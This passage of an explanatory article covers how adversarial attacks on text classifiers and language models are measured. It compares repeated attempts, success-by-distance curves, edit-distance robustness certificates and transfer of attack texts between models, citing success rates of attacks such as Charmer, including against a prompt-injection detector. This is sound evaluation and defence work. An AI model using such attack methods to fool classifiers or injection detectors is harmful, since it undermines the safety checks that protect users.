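Some errors may also be unrelated to the rewriting. When Lan and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Jev eight times, it gave at least one wrong answer on up to 10 per cent of tasks, depending on the group, and none in half of the 16 groups. Such errors matter most when an attack is weak. On simulated driving decisions, repeating the request produced errors on 3.2 per cent of tasks and four paraphrases produced them on 2.2 per cent, so an auditor who had tested only the paraphrases might have blamed the wording.

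### Two models with the same first-attempt rate

Suppose two models each fail on 30 per cent of first attempts. In the even model, every text has a 0.3 chance of failing at each independent attempt. In the split model, half the texts have a 0.6 chance and the other half can't fail at all. After n attempts, the expected shares of broken texts are

even model: 1 − 0.7ⁿ

split model: 0.5 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

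| Attempts per text | Even model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

An attacker with ten attempts at each text can break nearly every text on the even model but only half of them on the split model. Single attempts on fresh texts would not reveal this difference, however many were made, but a second attempt on the texts that survived the first would. It succeeds 30 per cent of the time on the even model and 17 per cent on the split model. With 100 texts, about 70 survive the first attempt, and the second breaks about 21 of those on the even model and 12 on the split model, which suggests a difference but is not enough to confirm it.

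Real models seem to lie between these extremes. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports that, on a set of emotional messages, one candidate per text succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time and five candidates 69.4 per cent, averaged over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If the texts were equally vulnerable and the five attempts independent, the second figure would have been 95 per cent. On film reviews with five sentiment labels, the rate rose from 41.4 to 69.4 per cent, while the same calculation predicts 93. Some texts may be much harder to attack than others, or the five candidates may be so alike that they fail together. We can't tell which from the totals, but *From Insight to Exploit* found that different attacks largely succeeded on the same texts, which makes the first explanation more likely.

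An older experiment shows the same pattern over more attempts. Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021), in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, wrote up to 20 altered versions of each text without querying the target model. On SST-2, a typical version lowered BERT's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points from 92.1 per cent. When a sentence counted as broken if any of its versions fooled the model, the drop was 23.6 points, so one attempt understated the damage by a factor of about four. If all sentences had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, about 74 per cent of the correctly labelled sentences would have been broken, instead of about 26 per cent.

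The gap can be far wider when the attacker searches with feedback. Lan and colleagues made four paraphrases of each task without using Jev's answers, and compared them with Charmer, an attack that changes individual characters and used an average of 5,756 calls per text. These are Jev's results on four collections, counting only successes that passed the label check:

| Texts | Four paraphrases | Charmer | Any of eight attacks |
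|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 1.0% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| MMLU knowledge questions | 1.0% | 28.4% | 52.0% |
| PromptShield, detecting injected instructions | 1.1% | 56.2% | 68.5% |
| SMS spam | 0.0% | 50.5% | 54.6% |

An auditor who had only the paraphrases would have found almost nothing wrong with this model, even though it fails on more than half of these texts under Charmer's search. Charmer had feedback, but it also made a kind of change that a paraphrase doesn't include, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

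Nobody told the rewriter to deceive Jev, so the low paraphrase rate still suggests that Jev copes well with people who happen to word a request differently. The even and split models would be equally reliable for these people, since someone who words a request once meets an error 30 per cent of the time with either. A first-attempt rate directly estimates this everyday reliability if the rewriter words things much as real users do.

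### Success at each distance

Distances add information that neither one attempt nor ten can give. For each allowed distance ε, let S(ε) be the share of texts that have an adversarial version within ε. Plotted against ε, this share can only rise or stay level, because every text that counts at 0.05 also counts at 0.10. Here is an invented example for two classifiers:

| Largest distance allowed | Classifier K | Classifier L |
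|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 75% |

Attacks succeed equally often against models K and L when the distance limit is 0.20. But K often fails on text that is nearly identical to the original, while L handles most of those cases and fails more often when the wording changes a lot. Neither model is more robust at every distance, so their ranking depends on which changes matter to the user.

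Unlike an average distance, the curve includes the texts on which the attack failed, which stay in the denominator but never count as broken. An attacker can also plot a curve from zero-shot perturbations by recording the distance of each success, but with one attempt per text, it will usually lie well below the curve from a search.

Even a long search gives only a lower bound on S(ε), because it may miss the closest success. When there are too many candidates to check, showing that none succeeds requires a proven limit on the model's behavior.

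### A guarantee for a few edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, prove such a limit for small text classifiers. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The proof starts from the model's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG. The label is therefore safe for

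k = margin / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.6 and G equal to 1, no change of two edits can produce an error.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues find a value for G by calculating the most that each layer of the network could magnify a difference between two texts, then multiplying the results. They also train the classifier with each layer's output divided by that layer's maximum, which keeps G at or below 1. The calculation needs only one pass through the model. On AG's news items, it took about 0.01 seconds per text, while testing every text within one edit took 29 seconds.

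Their results put an attack, an exhaustive test and the guarantee side by side. The table gives the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly, for one of the three versions they trained on each collection. The attack is Charmer again:

| Texts | No edits | One edit: after attack | One edit: all texts tested | One edit: certified | Two edits: after attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
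| AG | 74.8% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| IMDB | 60.6% | 46.9% | 46.7% | 8.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 78.0% | 71.3% |

At one edit, Charmer found nearly every failure, even though a news item can have up to about 86,000 neighbours at that distance. A failed search can thus be strong evidence of robustness when the attack is good and few changes are permitted. At two edits, the exhaustive test took too long, so the true robust accuracy on the news items is known only to lie between the 13.9 per cent guaranteed by the proof and the 46.5 per cent that remained after the attack.

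Training for the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, the same kind of classifier reached 86 to 89 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, but the method could certify none of its answers. The specially trained versions reached 63 to 67 per cent, with 7 to 11 per cent certified at one edit, and had only one convolutional layer. The method doesn't cover transformers, the design behind current language models, because there is no fixed limit on how much a transformer can magnify a difference between inputs.

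Edit distance is also a poor measure of rewording. Replacing "delight" with "joy" takes seven edits, far more than these certificates cover, while changing "now" to "not" takes one. A certificate that covers that one edit guarantees that the model's label stays the same, even when the edit changes the correct label.

*CERT-ED* (2024) obtains an edit-distance certificate in another way, from a classifier that averages its predictions over many random deletions of parts of a text. If each word has a 0.9 chance of deletion, two replaced words both disappear with probability 0.9², or 0.81. What remains of the original and altered texts is then identical, so a class's average score can differ between them by at most 0.19. A lead of more than 0.38 over every other class is therefore safe against two replacements. In practice the classifier estimates its averages from samples, so the guarantee holds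 with high probability rather than certainty.

Without a robustness certificate, a low success rate is only as convincing as the attacks used to measure it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences which had looked strong against fixed attacks were much weaker against attackers who adapted to them.

### Whether a success carries over to another model

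A successful attack proves a weakness in the version of the model that was tested. It may prove nothing about another model, and there is reason to expect that the adversarial texts closest to the original transfer least well to other models.

The reasoning comes from work on images. A model's decision boundary separates inputs that receive different labels. If an altered image lay well past the boundary, the attacker could move it slightly towards the original and still succeed, so the closest success sits almost exactly on the boundary. A second model with a slightly different boundary may label that image correctly. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which larger changes are more likely to fool other models but are easier to notice. Its method alters an image to fool one model and tests it on another, doubling the permitted change until the image fools both.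 It then repeatedly halves the remaining range to find the smallest change that still fools both.

Text follows this logic only loosely. Because no word lies between "delight" and "joy", the closest adversarial text may land far past the boundary in a single step. How well a text carries over probably depends more on how confidently the target model misclassifies it than on embedding distance. Suppose candidate B, at distance 0.09, makes the model 51 per cent confident that the review is negative, while candidate C, at 0.21, makes it 90 per cent confident. An update that shifts the scores by two percentage points could restore the correct label for B but not for C. If the confidences were swapped, the closer text would be more likely to keep fooling the model after an update.

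*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* provides the most direct evidence for text. It warns that an attack that stops as soon as its surrogate changes the label may fail on the real target. Aiming for the farthest cluster, rather than any other cluster, raised the success rate on the target from 37.1 to 45.5 per cent, while average similarity to the original fell from 0.978 to 0.969. Transfer improved noticeably as distance increased slightly, though the change of direction may have helped as much as the distance.

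Adversarial texts can transfer poorly even between closely related models. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) compared two models trained on the same data. Only 41 per cent of the TextFooler texts that fooled one model on the Amazon dataset also fooled the other. The paper's defence exploits this by changing the model slightly on every run.

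Lan and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They took the texts they had made by attacking Jev and sent them unchanged to five other models. The rates below count only texts that passed the label check, so they are higher than Charmer's rates above:

| Attack | What it changes | Calls per text | Success on Jev | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 5,756 | 93.1% | 12.9–28.2% |
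| SememePSO | Words | 2,027 | 37.4% | 4.7–18.5% |
| TextFooler | Words | 329 | 17.0% | 4.5–13.2% |
| PromptAttack, paraphrase | Whole sentences | 16 | 5.8% | 2.1–10.0% |
| SCPN, paraphrase | Whole sentences | 11 | 5.4% | 4.7–12.5% |

Charmer's success rate fell by more than two thirds on each of the five other models, while the SCPN paraphrases succeeded more often on four of them than on Jev. Long searches therefore seem to exploit features of the model they were run on. But Charmer still had the highest success rate on each of the other models, so its texts would be more useful than the paraphrases for attacking an unknown model. The rows are not fully comparable, because Charmer ran on only four of the 16 groups of tasks. The study also doesn't report embedding distances, so it shows the effect of tailoring a text to one model, not the effect of closeness.

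Changes much smaller than switching models can restore the original answer. Jev can answer by choosing from a list or by judging each option true or false. When Lan and colleagues changed only the question format, from list to true-or-false, the error rate on the same texts fell from 28.7 to 20.3 per cent.

Transfer is also weak evidence that a text is valid. If a rewrite changes the correct label, every good classifier should change its answer, so invalid texts may transfer best. This is one reason to be cautious about Dynamic Deceptor's texts, which transferred to other models 68 to 100 per cent of the time.

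Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested adversarial texts made with other models on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, and found that newer versions were not consistently more robust. One version of GPT-3.5 did worse on the classification texts than the versions before and after it. When an old text stops working on a new version, the update may have fixed a weakness or only moved the boundary past that text. A fresh attack on the new version can help to show which happened.

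### Choosing an aim for the task

Zero-shot perturbations are the better choice for a quick audit because they cover many texts with few calls. The auditor should report the result as a minimum, and can use any spare calls to try again on the texts where the first attempt failed. This second attempt gives a first idea of whether the weakness is widespread or limited to certain texts.

Testing a claim that a model is robust within some distance requires a minimal-distance attack, which searches for exactly the texts the claim is about. If the search finds no success within that distance, it supports the claim in proportion to how thoroughly it covered the permitted changes. A first attempt may refute the claim by luck, but a failed one adds very little support.

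Comparing models is harder, because the ranking can depend on which model was attacked to produce the texts. Lan and colleagues selected 141 text perturbations, all made by attacking Jev, and tested 30 models on them. Jev had the highest accuracy on the original texts, at 97.9 per cent, and the lowest on the altered ones, at 27.0 per cent. It may be no weaker than the other models, since nobody searched for texts that would fool them. A fair comparison would use zero-shot perturbations written without using any of the models, or run the same search on each model with the same limit on model calls and compare the curves of success against distance.

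Comparing the models also requires their accuracy on the original texts. GLiNER2.5-Decide had the lowest attack success rate in that test, erring on only 11.4 per cent of the altered texts whose originals it had handled correctly. But it was right on only 49.6 per cent of the originals and 46.8 per cent of the altered texts. OpenAI's decision model had a larger drop in accuracy, from 91.4 to 77.9 per cent, but still got far more of the altered texts right than GLiNER2.5-Decide did.
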